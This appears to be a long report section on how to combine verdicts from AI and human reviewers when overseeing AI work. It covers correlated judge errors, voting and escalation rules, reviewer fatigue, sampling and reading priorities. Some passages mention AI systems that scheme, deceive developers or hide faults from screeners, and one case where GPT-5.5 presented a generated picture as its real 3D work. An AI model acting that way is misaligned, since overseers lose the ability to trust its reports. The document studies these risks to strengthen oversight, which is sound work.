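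In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had labelled every pair. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. If their errors had been independent, their majority should have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge. In three further tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

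"Right" here means agreeing with most of the 100 people, and some of the sentences are ambiguous. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.7. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

More judges didn't help much either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same collections of questions and found that 32 judges were still worth only about two people when measured by whether the panel matched the majority. The panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people when measured by how well it reproduced the spread of human opinion.

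A panel can be useful even when its effective number of independent judges is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check product labels for online shops. They were worth about 2.6 independent judges, yet the panel did better than any of its members.

The overlap looks larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, which makes the three forecasters worth about 1.2 independent ones. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among people. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so some of this overlap is bad luck. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

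*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On a leaderboard where each question had three wrong answers, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

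Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models compared came from different developers. Their similarity measure discounts chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, which suggests that the trend doesn't arise just because capable models fail on the hardest questions, where all models fail.

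All these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and most used short questions with fixed answers. Errors in code review may overlap less, because a reviewer can go wrong in many more ways. Still, the trend that Goel and colleagues found is a reason not to expect better models alone to solve the problem.

### Judges that favour answers like their own

Similar errors also affect how a model judges another model's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's answers. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

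A judge without an answer key tends to accept an answer that it would have given itself, so it misses mistakes that it would also make. This can happen even if the judge has no preference for a familiar style. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

Earlier research that Goel and colleagues cite found that models also favour their own output. This preference is harder to interpret, because a model's output may in fact be better. Either way, a model that reviews its own work is likely to miss its own mistakes, so a team should give little weight to a coding agent's approval of its own code. Having another model from the same family review the code solves only part of the problem.

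### Would a more varied panel help?

Mixing model families seems to help a little, but not reliably. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. At those rates, ten judges from one family would be equivalent to 1.7 independent judges, and ten from different families to 2.5. Kohli found a much smaller difference, about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the three most similar pairs of judges each combined models from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of independent judges from 2.2 to 1.9, partly because the panel was smaller.

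Choosing reviewers by their measured errors may work better than choosing them by developer. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. This made the panel's errors more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, even though the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd out of 32 when judging alone. These gains are small, and a principal needs a set of items with trusted answers to choose such a panel.

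None of these studies shows that adding people to an AI panel helps, and Kohli leaves the question open. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones in the same data, which gives some reason for hope. If three AI reviewers have errors that correlate at 0.4, they are worth 1.7 independent reviewers. Adding a fourth AI reviewer of the same kind would raise that to 1.8, while adding an equally accurate person whose errors correlate with theirs at only 0.1 would raise it to 2.3.

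The person would have to judge before seeing the AI's verdict, unlike the participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. If the person adopts the panel's mistakes, their vote adds very little evidence.

### Twelve parts and twelve verdicts

When each reviewer checks a different part, their small chances of missing a fault add up. Suppose that each of 12 parts contains one fault and each reviewer has a 98% chance of catching it. The chance that they catch all 12 is 0.98¹², or 78%. Raising that to 95% would require each reviewer to catch 99.6% of faults.

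Most parts of a decent program won't contain a serious fault. If each part has a 10% chance of containing one, the chance that any fault gets past the reviewers is only 2.4%. Whether 98% is good enough therefore depends on how likely each part was to contain a serious fault before review.

A second reviewer for every part would raise the chance of catching all 12 faults from 78% to 99.5% if the two reviewers' misses were independent. If their misses correlated at 0.3, the chance would rise to 93%.

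Correlation between reviewers of different parts makes missed faults occur together without changing their average number. Suppose all 12 reviewers are copies of one model and, in the extreme case, succeed or fail together. They catch every fault 98% of the time and miss all 12 the other 2%. The average number of missed faults stays at 0.24, but the principal now faces a rare large failure instead of frequent small ones. Dividing a checklist among copies of one model, as Akinwande and colleagues did, offers no protection against a blind spot they all share.

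### Sound parts and a wrong conclusion

Sometimes the principal wants a conclusion about the whole, such as whether an AI system is safe to release. That conclusion can be wrong even if every reviewer judged their part correctly, the parts fit together and nobody changed them afterwards. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving make this argument in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* about a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to decide whether the next AI system is safe.

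The research has to produce an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that the new system is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers can't measure this directly, because letting a dangerous system loose to see what it does could cause the harm the assessment is meant to prevent. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and studies of the system's internal workings. Each piece of evidence leaves some doubt, and someone has to combine the evidence into one estimate.

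Separate verdicts would be easy to combine if the doubts about them were unrelated. Bowkis and colleagues argue that they will be related because the agents share training and data, the human reviewers share biases, and the studies share methods and assumptions. They imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten fail. Even if each paper states its own uncertainty correctly, the overall assessment will be overconfident if it treats this shared doubt as ten separate ones.

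An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Before any research, the chance of scheming is 50%. Each paper reports a reassuring result and correctly gives its theory a 90% chance of being right. If the theory is right, a safe system would produce that result 80% of the time and a scheming one 40% of the time. If the theory is wrong, both would produce it 80% of the time, so the result would be no evidence about whether the system is scheming.

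| Reassuring papers | Chance of scheming if each paper has its own theory | Chance of scheming if all share one theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 14% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 9% |

Someone who wrongly treats ten papers that rely on one theory as separate evidence will report a risk of 0.3% when the true risk is 9%. Another ninety papers that rely on the same theory would hardly change the true risk, but one more paper of the same quality that relies on a different theory would cut it to about 5%.

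The logic is hard to dispute. A similar mistake contributed to the inflated ratings of mortgage securities before 2008. The rating agencies' models badly underestimated how many borrowers would default together when house prices fell nationwide.

The argument is weaker when someone can safely test the whole. Bun's tests ran the assembled program, so they could expose a false assumption even if every reviewer believed it. Science has also corrected many shared errors. Most nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and new theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but point out that a wrong safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

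They also argue that the problem will be worse for AI research than for human research, partly because agents can produce far more studies, with more hidden connections between them. The measured overlap in AI errors gives this some support. But AI agents make it easy to repeat a study under a rival theory, and the principal can require them to do so.

### Writing down what the evidence depends on

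Engineers who write safety cases have a partial remedy, which the paper mentions. A *Bayesian belief network* is a diagram with arrows from each assumption to the findings that depend on it, and probabilities for how they are related. In the example, one theory would have arrows to all ten papers, and the calculation would give 9%. The diagram also lets the principal see how much evidence would remain if an assumption were false.

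Such a map can include only assumptions that somebody has noticed. Studies may also be dependent as a group even when no two of them are, and dependence can change suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't fails at once.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest research into "compactification", in which an AI agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Its score would depend on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People could then check the few studies properly. However, a condensed version that predicts the original conclusions well would presumably repeat any false assumption the originals share. If an agent instead picked out the most important existing papers, people would have to trust its choice.

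Debate and similar methods don't yet solve this either, because they assume that combining the answers to smaller questions is straightforward. That assumption holds when the conclusion follows logically from the steps, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other.

### Majority, veto, weights or escalation

Majority voting makes sense only when reviewers answer the same question. Eleven sound modules can't make up for a twelfth that lets intruders into the system, so a reviewer responsible for a separate module needs the power to block it. But if each of 12 reviewers independently rejects sound work 5% of the time, a flawless program gets past all of them only 54% of the time. A reviewer who blocks a module should therefore send back only that module, with evidence of the fault, and the other approvals should stand unless the repair affects them. Otherwise the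 program could stall as often as the bills that the House sent to several committees.

When several reviewers judge the same item, the principal has more options. One is *escalation*, passing an item from a cheaper reviewer to a more capable or more authoritative one. In the table, three reviewers each catch 80% of faulty items and wrongly reject 10% of sound ones. The "correlated" columns assume that the three reviewers always give the same verdict on 40% of items and judge the rest independently, which gives a correlation of 0.4. The table also assumes that the senior reviewer never makes a mistake.

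| Rule | Faults caught, independent | Sound work rejected, independent | Faults caught, correlated | Sound work rejected, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Majority decides | 90% | 3% | 86% | 6% |
| Any reviewer may block | 99% | 27% | 92% | 20% |
| Disagreements go to a senior reviewer | 99% | 0.1% | 92% | 4% |

Letting any single reviewer reject an item catches more faults than majority voting but also rejects much more sound work. If a tenth of all items are faulty, each extra fault caught comes with about 23 extra false rejections. That many is acceptable for software that controls a power station but not for a draft memo.

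Escalation looks best, but the senior reviewer has to examine 29% of items when errors are independent. With correlated errors, this falls to 17%, but the panel also agrees on more mistakes, which the senior reviewer never sees.

In Kohli's data, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, and their majority was right on 63% of those. On the 319 unanimous items, it was right 91% of the time. Escalating every disagreement would have sent about 250 of the panel's 280 mistakes to another reviewer, who would have had to review two thirds of the items. The other 29 mistakes were unanimous, so this rule would have missed them. A principal who uses it should also escalate a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

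Weighted voting gives better reviewers more influence. If errors are independent, the best weight for a reviewer who is right with probability *p* is the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). A reviewer who is right 90% of the time then outvotes two who are right 70% of the time, but not three. In Kohli's main test, weighting the judges by accuracy raised the panel's score only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Weighting can reduce the influence of weak judges, but it can't add evidence that all the judges lack.

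Averaging scores is risky when reviewers check different things. If nine specialists give a program 9 out of 10 and the security specialist gives it 2, the average is 8.3. A principal who sees only the average would probably release the program.

### Letting AI advisers settle their differences

Reviewers who disagree could discuss the matter before anyone decides. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two forms of discussion on 620 expert-level questions where two AI advisers had given different answers and one of them was right. A weaker model acted as the judge. In a debate, each adviser had to defend its original answer. In disagreement resolution, the advisers looked for the exact point on which they differed, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. Both methods allowed up to five turns.

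| Arrangement | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No advice | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Independent advice from both advisers | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Since one of the two advisers was always right, choosing between them at random would have scored 50%, about the same as debate. Disagreement resolution did better, but the judge contributed little, because the advisers reached agreement at least 96% of the time and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. In more than a third of all cases, the advisers agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap.

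Always following the more accurate adviser would have scored 64.6%, slightly better than disagreement resolution, but this varied by pair. Discussion between GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 scored higher than Kimi alone (67.6% against 64.9%), while discussion between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower than Claude alone (56.5% against 64.4%). A principal who has reliable records of each adviser's accuracy may therefore gain nothing from the discussion. Disagreement resolution also lost its advantage over debate with stronger judges, who scored about three percentage points higher with debate.

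Weighting the advisers' answers by their stated confidence would not have helped much, because the paper's calibration scores imply that they were nearly as confident when wrong as when right. People may judge their own certainty better, but *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the AI Security Institute, lists weighting human raters by confidence as an open question, along with whether raters should discuss their views first.

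A principal who lets reviewers confer should keep their original verdicts, because once the reviewers agree, the disagreement that would have triggered escalation is no longer visible. For an important decision, an initial split is a good reason to involve a stronger reviewer even if the first two now agree. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the reviewers are honest, but a dishonest one could use the discussion to win the other over.

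### What the person who combines the verdicts must read

Combining verdicts well takes more than a list of approvals. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* includes a design task in which GPT-5.5 supplied a 3D model and an attractive picture of a bathroom. The 3D model was misshapen and untextured, and GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator. A reviewer who saw only the picture might have approved it, while one who saw only the 3D model would have reported poor work. Someone had to compare the two to discover that the picture was fake.

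The person who combines verdicts needs to know what each reviewer examined and what they took on trust. If a reviewer writes "safe if only administrators can write to this folder" instead of just "safe", the combiner can check that condition against the other reviewers' findings. The combiner should also read every objection that others overruled, and any verdicts that reviewers gave before conferring.

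Reading the verdicts of 12 reviewers might take an hour. With a thousand AI reviewers, whoever combines the verdicts runs short of review capacity too. Sorting the verdicts by the assumptions they rely on, instead of by module, helps. If 400 approvals rely on the same claim about who can write to a folder, checking that claim is more useful than rereading any one approval. Software can do the sorting if reviewers state their assumptions in a standard form, but it can't list an assumption that no reviewer noticed making.

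## What should human reviewers read themselves?

AI reviewers can return almost any number of verdicts, but people have a roughly fixed number of hours for reading. The principal has to decide which outputs get those hours. That decision depends partly on how people behave when they have too much to review, because assigning them more reading achieves little if they have stopped paying attention.

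### How people review under pressure

In *Like drinking from a firehose*, Tate and Yang describe the pressure on expert reviewers in New Zealand. The person drafting a report used to do about 80% of the work and the expert reviewing it 20%. Now an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in under half an hour, and the reviewer does more than 80% of the work. Some reviewers cope by letting some faults pass. The account draws on an industry panel rather than systematic interviews, so it can't show how many faults get through.

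For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched agents work. When they reviewed the results, many treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof of correct code, skimmed, or trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. Others still read every line of important code. The interviews show which shortcuts developers take, but not how much harm results.

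In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 Python programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't catch, and participants knew that the tests covered only the basics. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five, and they were hardly more confident when they succeeded. Successful attempts took 10.8 minutes on average and failures took 5.8, although some of the extra time was presumably spent on the repair.

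In other tasks the tests failed visibly. When a task with a hidden fault came right after one of these, participants fixed the fault in 12 of 24 attempts. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. Alertness seems to fade quickly, but only six people made those 11 attempts.

Many AI agents also ask permission before they act, and people who get many of these requests may start to approve them automatically, which researchers call *approval fatigue*. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 96 of 238 requests for actions that went beyond the agent's task. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking each time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. User review contributed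 to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had switched to automatic approval.

People approve unsafe requests partly because many requests tell them too little, not only because they are tired. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt and 24% when a fuller display explained the consequences. With the fuller display, they also approved fewer legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%. A plain log of the agent's earlier actions reduced unsafe approvals to 33%, so most of the improvement came from simply having the facts.

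Rare faults are hard to find even with good information. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. As AI output improves, reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of the faults that remain.

### Habit or justified trust?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code on GitHub over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

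Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely cause. But they had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the study, so the code may have improved. If it did, reviewers may have been sensible to check it less closely.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a model of when checking less makes sense. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find a fault if there is one and ten minutes to repair it, while a fault that slips through costs 600 minutes later. Checking pays only if the share of faulty drafts, *q*, exceeds 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%. Above that, the best checking time in minutes is

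5 × ln(*q* ÷ 0.85%).

If 10% of drafts are faulty, the reviewer should check each for about 12 minutes, and 0.85% of drafts will go out with a fault. A reviewer who wrongly believes that only 1% are faulty will check each for less than a minute, and 8.5% will go out with a fault. That reviewer looks more productive, but each draft takes about 33 minutes more in total, including the time spent dealing with faults.

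Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer checking figures in business briefs. When the reviewer was told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The test didn't include human reviewers, who may respond differently.

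There is less evidence on lost skill. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Developers who used AI ended up worse at reading and debugging code than those who didn't, and weren't significantly faster on average. This shows that AI can prevent people from gaining a skill, which is different from losing one they already have.

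The best evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres where doctors had started to use AI in some colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so AI may not explain the whole fall. Nobody has shown the same effect in experienced code reviewers, but it would matter if it occurred, because skill affects how many faults people fix. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference.

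### What a random sample can find

The simplest way to choose what people read is at random. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which ten are faulty. If people read *r* of them, the chance that their sample contains at least one faulty output is about

1 − (1 − *r* ÷ 10,000)¹⁰.

Reading 300 outputs gives a 26% chance of finding at least one of the ten faults, and a 95% chance requires reading about 2,600. A sample of 2,600 would still contain only two or three of the ten on average. If reviewers also miss 30% of the faults in the outputs they read, as Wolfe's searchers did, reading 300 gives a 19% chance of finding at least one, and a 95% chance requires reading about 3,700.

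Random sampling works much better for common faults. If 100 of the 10,000 outputs were faulty, reading 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. By the same arithmetic, a sample of 300 with no faults is good evidence that fewer than about 1% of outputs are faulty, but not that fewer than 0.1% are. In Lijo's example, where checking is no longer worthwhile once the fault rate is below 0.85%, a principal would need to see 352 faultless drafts in a row to be 95% confident that it could stop checking.

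### Letting an AI choose what people read

An AI screener can look at all 10,000 outputs and pass the suspicious ones to people. If ten outputs are faulty, and the screener flags 90% of faulty outputs and 2% of sound ones, people read nine faulty outputs and about 200 sound ones. A random sample of about 209 outputs would contain 0.2 faulty ones on average.

The advantage disappears if the screener misses the most harmful fault. Suppose nine of the ten faults would each do one unit of harm, and the tenth would do 1,000.

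| Fault the screener misses | Faults sent to people | Harm those faults would do |
|---|---|---|
| A minor one | 9 of 10 | 1,008 of 1,009 units |
| The serious one | 9 of 10 | 9 of 1,009 units |

The screener's catch rate is 90% in both rows. A screener is especially likely to miss a serious fault if it shares a blind spot with the AI that did the work, or if that AI is trying to hide something. Reading the flagged items more carefully won't help, because the missed fault isn't among them.

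People could also read a random sample of the items that the screener passed. If they have time for 300 items, they can read the 209 flagged ones and 91 others. Those 91 have less than a 1% chance of including the one serious fault, but sampling can reveal a kind of fault that the screener repeatedly misses. If one in every thousand unflagged items has the same kind of fault, a weekly sample of 91 has a 9% chance of including one in the first week and a 99% chance over a year.

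A simulation of US food-assistance payments illustrates the benefit of reading unflagged cases. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), people either reviewed only the cases an AI flagged or also carried out ordinary reviews of other cases. When the AI's detection rate fell from 100% of detectable errors to 60%, the number of jurisdictions that met the target for payment errors fell from 21 to 17 with flagged cases alone, and from 27 to 25 with ordinary reviews as well.

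An ordinary random sample measures the screener's catch rate poorly when faults are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which 2% of items are defective. A sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one lowers the measured catch rate from 100% to 50%. Testing the screener on 40 known defects gives a much steadier figure. But known defects, like planted faults, may be unusually easy to catch, so the principal needs both the test and the random sample.

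### Waiting for complaints

Legislatures can also save reading time by relying on complaints. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz tried to explain why Congress seemed to neglect its duty to oversee government agencies. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In a *police patrol*, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. With *fire alarms*, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to inspect agency decisions and complain, and then investigates their complaints.

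McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms. With patrols, Congress spends most of its time on decisions nobody objects to and still misses violations outside the sample. With fire alarms, the people affected do most of the searching, and members of Congress get credit for solving their constituents' problems. Congress could therefore look inactive while overseeing agencies effectively.

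Critics pointed out that the people who complain aren't always the people who suffer most. A trade association can pay lawyers to watch an agency, while thousands of people who each lose a little may never organise. Some groups raise false alarms to get their way. Joel Aberbach found that congressional committees did much more active oversight in the 1970s and early 1980s than before, so Congress did not rely on fire alarms alone.

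Complaints are a good way to find many software faults. After the Bun translation, real projects ran into the new limit on file names, which made the fault obvious. Suppose each user affected by a fault has a 1% chance of recognising and reporting it. If 1,000 users are affected, a report is almost certain, but if ten are affected, the chance is about 10%. A principal can raise that chance by making reports easy to submit and having someone read them.

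Some harms give nobody a reason or an opportunity to complain in time. A slow harm, like the cancers caused by asbestos, may appear decades after the decision that led to it. Victims may never notice a hidden harm. For example, someone whose loan application an AI system wrongly rejects may assume the decision was fair. Anyone who discovers a secret way into a computer system may prefer to use it rather than report it. If the harm is irreversible, even a prompt complaint comes too late. Complaints are more likely to come too late when many AI agents act quickly on one another's output. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that problems in such systems may accumulate faster than people can intervene.

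AI may also weaken the original objection to patrols, that they took too much of legislators' time. Caputo argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that AI could let courts and Congress search large records and find the assumptions behind a decision with far fewer resources. But an AI that patrols has the same weakness as any other screener, so people still need to choose some of what it checks.

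### Sending people the items where the AI is unsure

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) have made the best-developed case for combining people and AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they argue that the two make different mistakes, so together they can do better than either alone. They tested this by having raters judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate.

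The AI rater judged every sentence 50 times, and the share of judgments that agreed served as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest.

| Source of the verdicts | Accuracy on all sentences |
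|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People did best when they saw the AI's search results and quotations but not its conclusion. When the AI also gave a verdict with reasons or a confidence score, people followed it too often on sentences it had got wrong. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

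The gains are real but probably slightly overstated. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences. Some raters in the last row had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In a later round, individual raters working unaided reached 82.7%, up from 75.1% at the start, and seeing the AI's evidence no longer helped raters.

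A larger study found that combining people and AI can also fail. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including agents' plans and possible cases of deception. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%.

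Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the combined verdicts averaged 0.3 percentage points worse than those of the people or the model alone, whichever was better. People who received AI help were also less useful as a check. When Sonnet was wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, while groups who saw its three leading answers were right 20.6% of the time. The researchers did not randomise who received help, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

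The study partly answers the question Kohli left open about adding people to a panel of AI judges. People's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with the models' errors, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. People therefore bring some separate evidence, but a principal can use it only with a good way to tell when people are likely to be right. DeepMind's rater had such a measure for one well-defined task. Before sending people the items where an AI is unsure, a principal should check on a sample that people do better than the AI on those items.

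Jain and colleagues also argue that people will still be needed when AI raters become more accurate, because human values change and an AI rater might deceive its developers. In an online discussion with Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, a critic replied that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of people would decide, so the committee wouldn't need to meet. The researchers answered that checking the predictions would still require asking people. Their answer justifies regular human checks, though perhaps far fewer than today.

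### How much review is enough?

Azevedo's theory of oversight gives a minimum for how much output people must review to reach a quality target. If the AI is right on a share *a* of items, and reviewers correct a share *c* of the errors they see, then reviewing a fraction *f* of items at random raises quality to *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* × *f*. To reach a target *T*, the principal needs

*f* ≥ (*T* − *a*) ÷ ((1 − *a*) × *c*).

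If an AI is right 55% of the time and reviewers correct 65% of the errors in the output they review, they must review 85% of the output to reach 80% accuracy. If the AI improves to 75%, they need to review only 31%. Even then, the same reviewers could not reach 95%, because reviewing everything would give about 91%.

Choosing items well can reduce how much reviewers need to read. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's, probably because the second system's errors were easier to pick out in advance.

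Azevedo also calculates how to distribute supervised work across tasks, and the amount peaks for tasks that the AI gets right about 75% of the time. When the AI is much less accurate, reviewers spend their time redoing its work, and when it is much more accurate, they rarely find anything to correct. The theory rests on simulations, and its basic form counts every item equally, so it gives a principal no basis for reading a money transfer before a picture caption.

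### A reading order

To account for the stakes, the principal can estimate how much harm an hour of reading is likely to prevent:

priority = *p* × *d* × *H* ÷ *t*.

Here *p* is the chance of a serious fault, *d* is the chance that this reader would catch it, *H* is the harm that catching it now would prevent, and *t* is the reading time in hours. *H* is higher when the stakes are high or the damage can't be repaired later. Novel work and disagreement between reviewers are reasons to raise *p*. The numbers in the table are invented.

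| Output | *p* | *d* | *H* | *t* | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletion of old customer records | 1% | 80% | 10,000 | 0.5 | 160 |
| Payments code of a kind the AI hasn't written before | 10% | 60% | 500 | 1 | 30 |
| Internal report on which AI reviewers disagree | 30% | 70% | 20 | 0.25 | 17 |
| Routine change to a web page | 2% | 90% | 5 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Safety argument outside the reader's field | 10% | 2% | 1,000 | 2 | 1 |

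The deletion comes first even though it is the least likely to be faulty. If the company kept a backup for a month, catching the mistake beforehand might prevent only 100 units of harm, and the priority would drop from 160 to 1.6. The safety argument comes last because this reader would rarely notice a fault in it, even if it had one. It should go to a reader who is better at finding such faults, and should not be approved because of its low score.

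The numbers will usually be rough guesses, but they suggest an order that a principal can follow without calculating anything:

1. Set aside some hours for a random sample of all output, including items that every AI reviewer approved.
2. Read high-stakes, irreversible actions before they happen, whatever the AI reviewers say about them.
3. Read important work of a kind for which the AI or its reviewers have no track record.
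4. Read items on which reviewers disagree, starting with those that could do the most harm.
5. Use the remaining time for other items that a screener has flagged.

The random sample needs its own reading time because most of its items score too low to be read otherwise. The sample is also the only part of the list that can reveal errors in the principal's estimates of *p*. Readers shouldn't know which items come from the sample, since they may relax if they know a screener has already passed an item.

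The rule for irreversible actions shouldn't depend on an AI's opinion of whether the action is safe. A simple list can cover most of them, such as deleting data, moving money, publishing something or changing who has access to a system. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners deciding whether to approve an action already considered whether they could undo it, but permission requests often didn't include that information. A list of single actions can still miss a series of steps that are harmless individually but harmful together, so people need to see what the whole task will do.

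Many organisations currently have people review whatever the machines don't. The firm that He and colleagues studied kept pace with its extra pull requests by routing work around human review. In popular GitHub projects, AI reviewers alone handled 59% of the agent-written pull requests that had a recorded review, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), though some people may have read the code without commenting. Neither case suggests that anyone decided what people should review based on what could go wrong.

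### If people see only the hard cases

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle unusual events, even though they learned to handle those events by doing routine work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her argument to AI agents and conclude that overseeing them damages the abilities oversight requires. A reviewer who sees only disputed payments code may forget what ordinary payments code looks like, and junior staff may never learn. Tate and Yang ask where the next expert reviewers will come from if companies stop hiring junior staff.

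The argument is plausible, though most of the evidence for it comes from other kinds of automation. Practice with feedback also seems to help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through the experiment, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The experiment's design doesn't show how much of the gain came from feedback and how much from practice. DeepMind's raters also improved over successive rounds, so reviewing can build skill if people do enough of it themselves.

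The random sample includes some ordinary work but few faults to learn from, and planted faults can supply more. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searches with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. A principal that already plants faults to test its reviewers can also use them for practice, provided it tells the reviewers afterwards what they missed.

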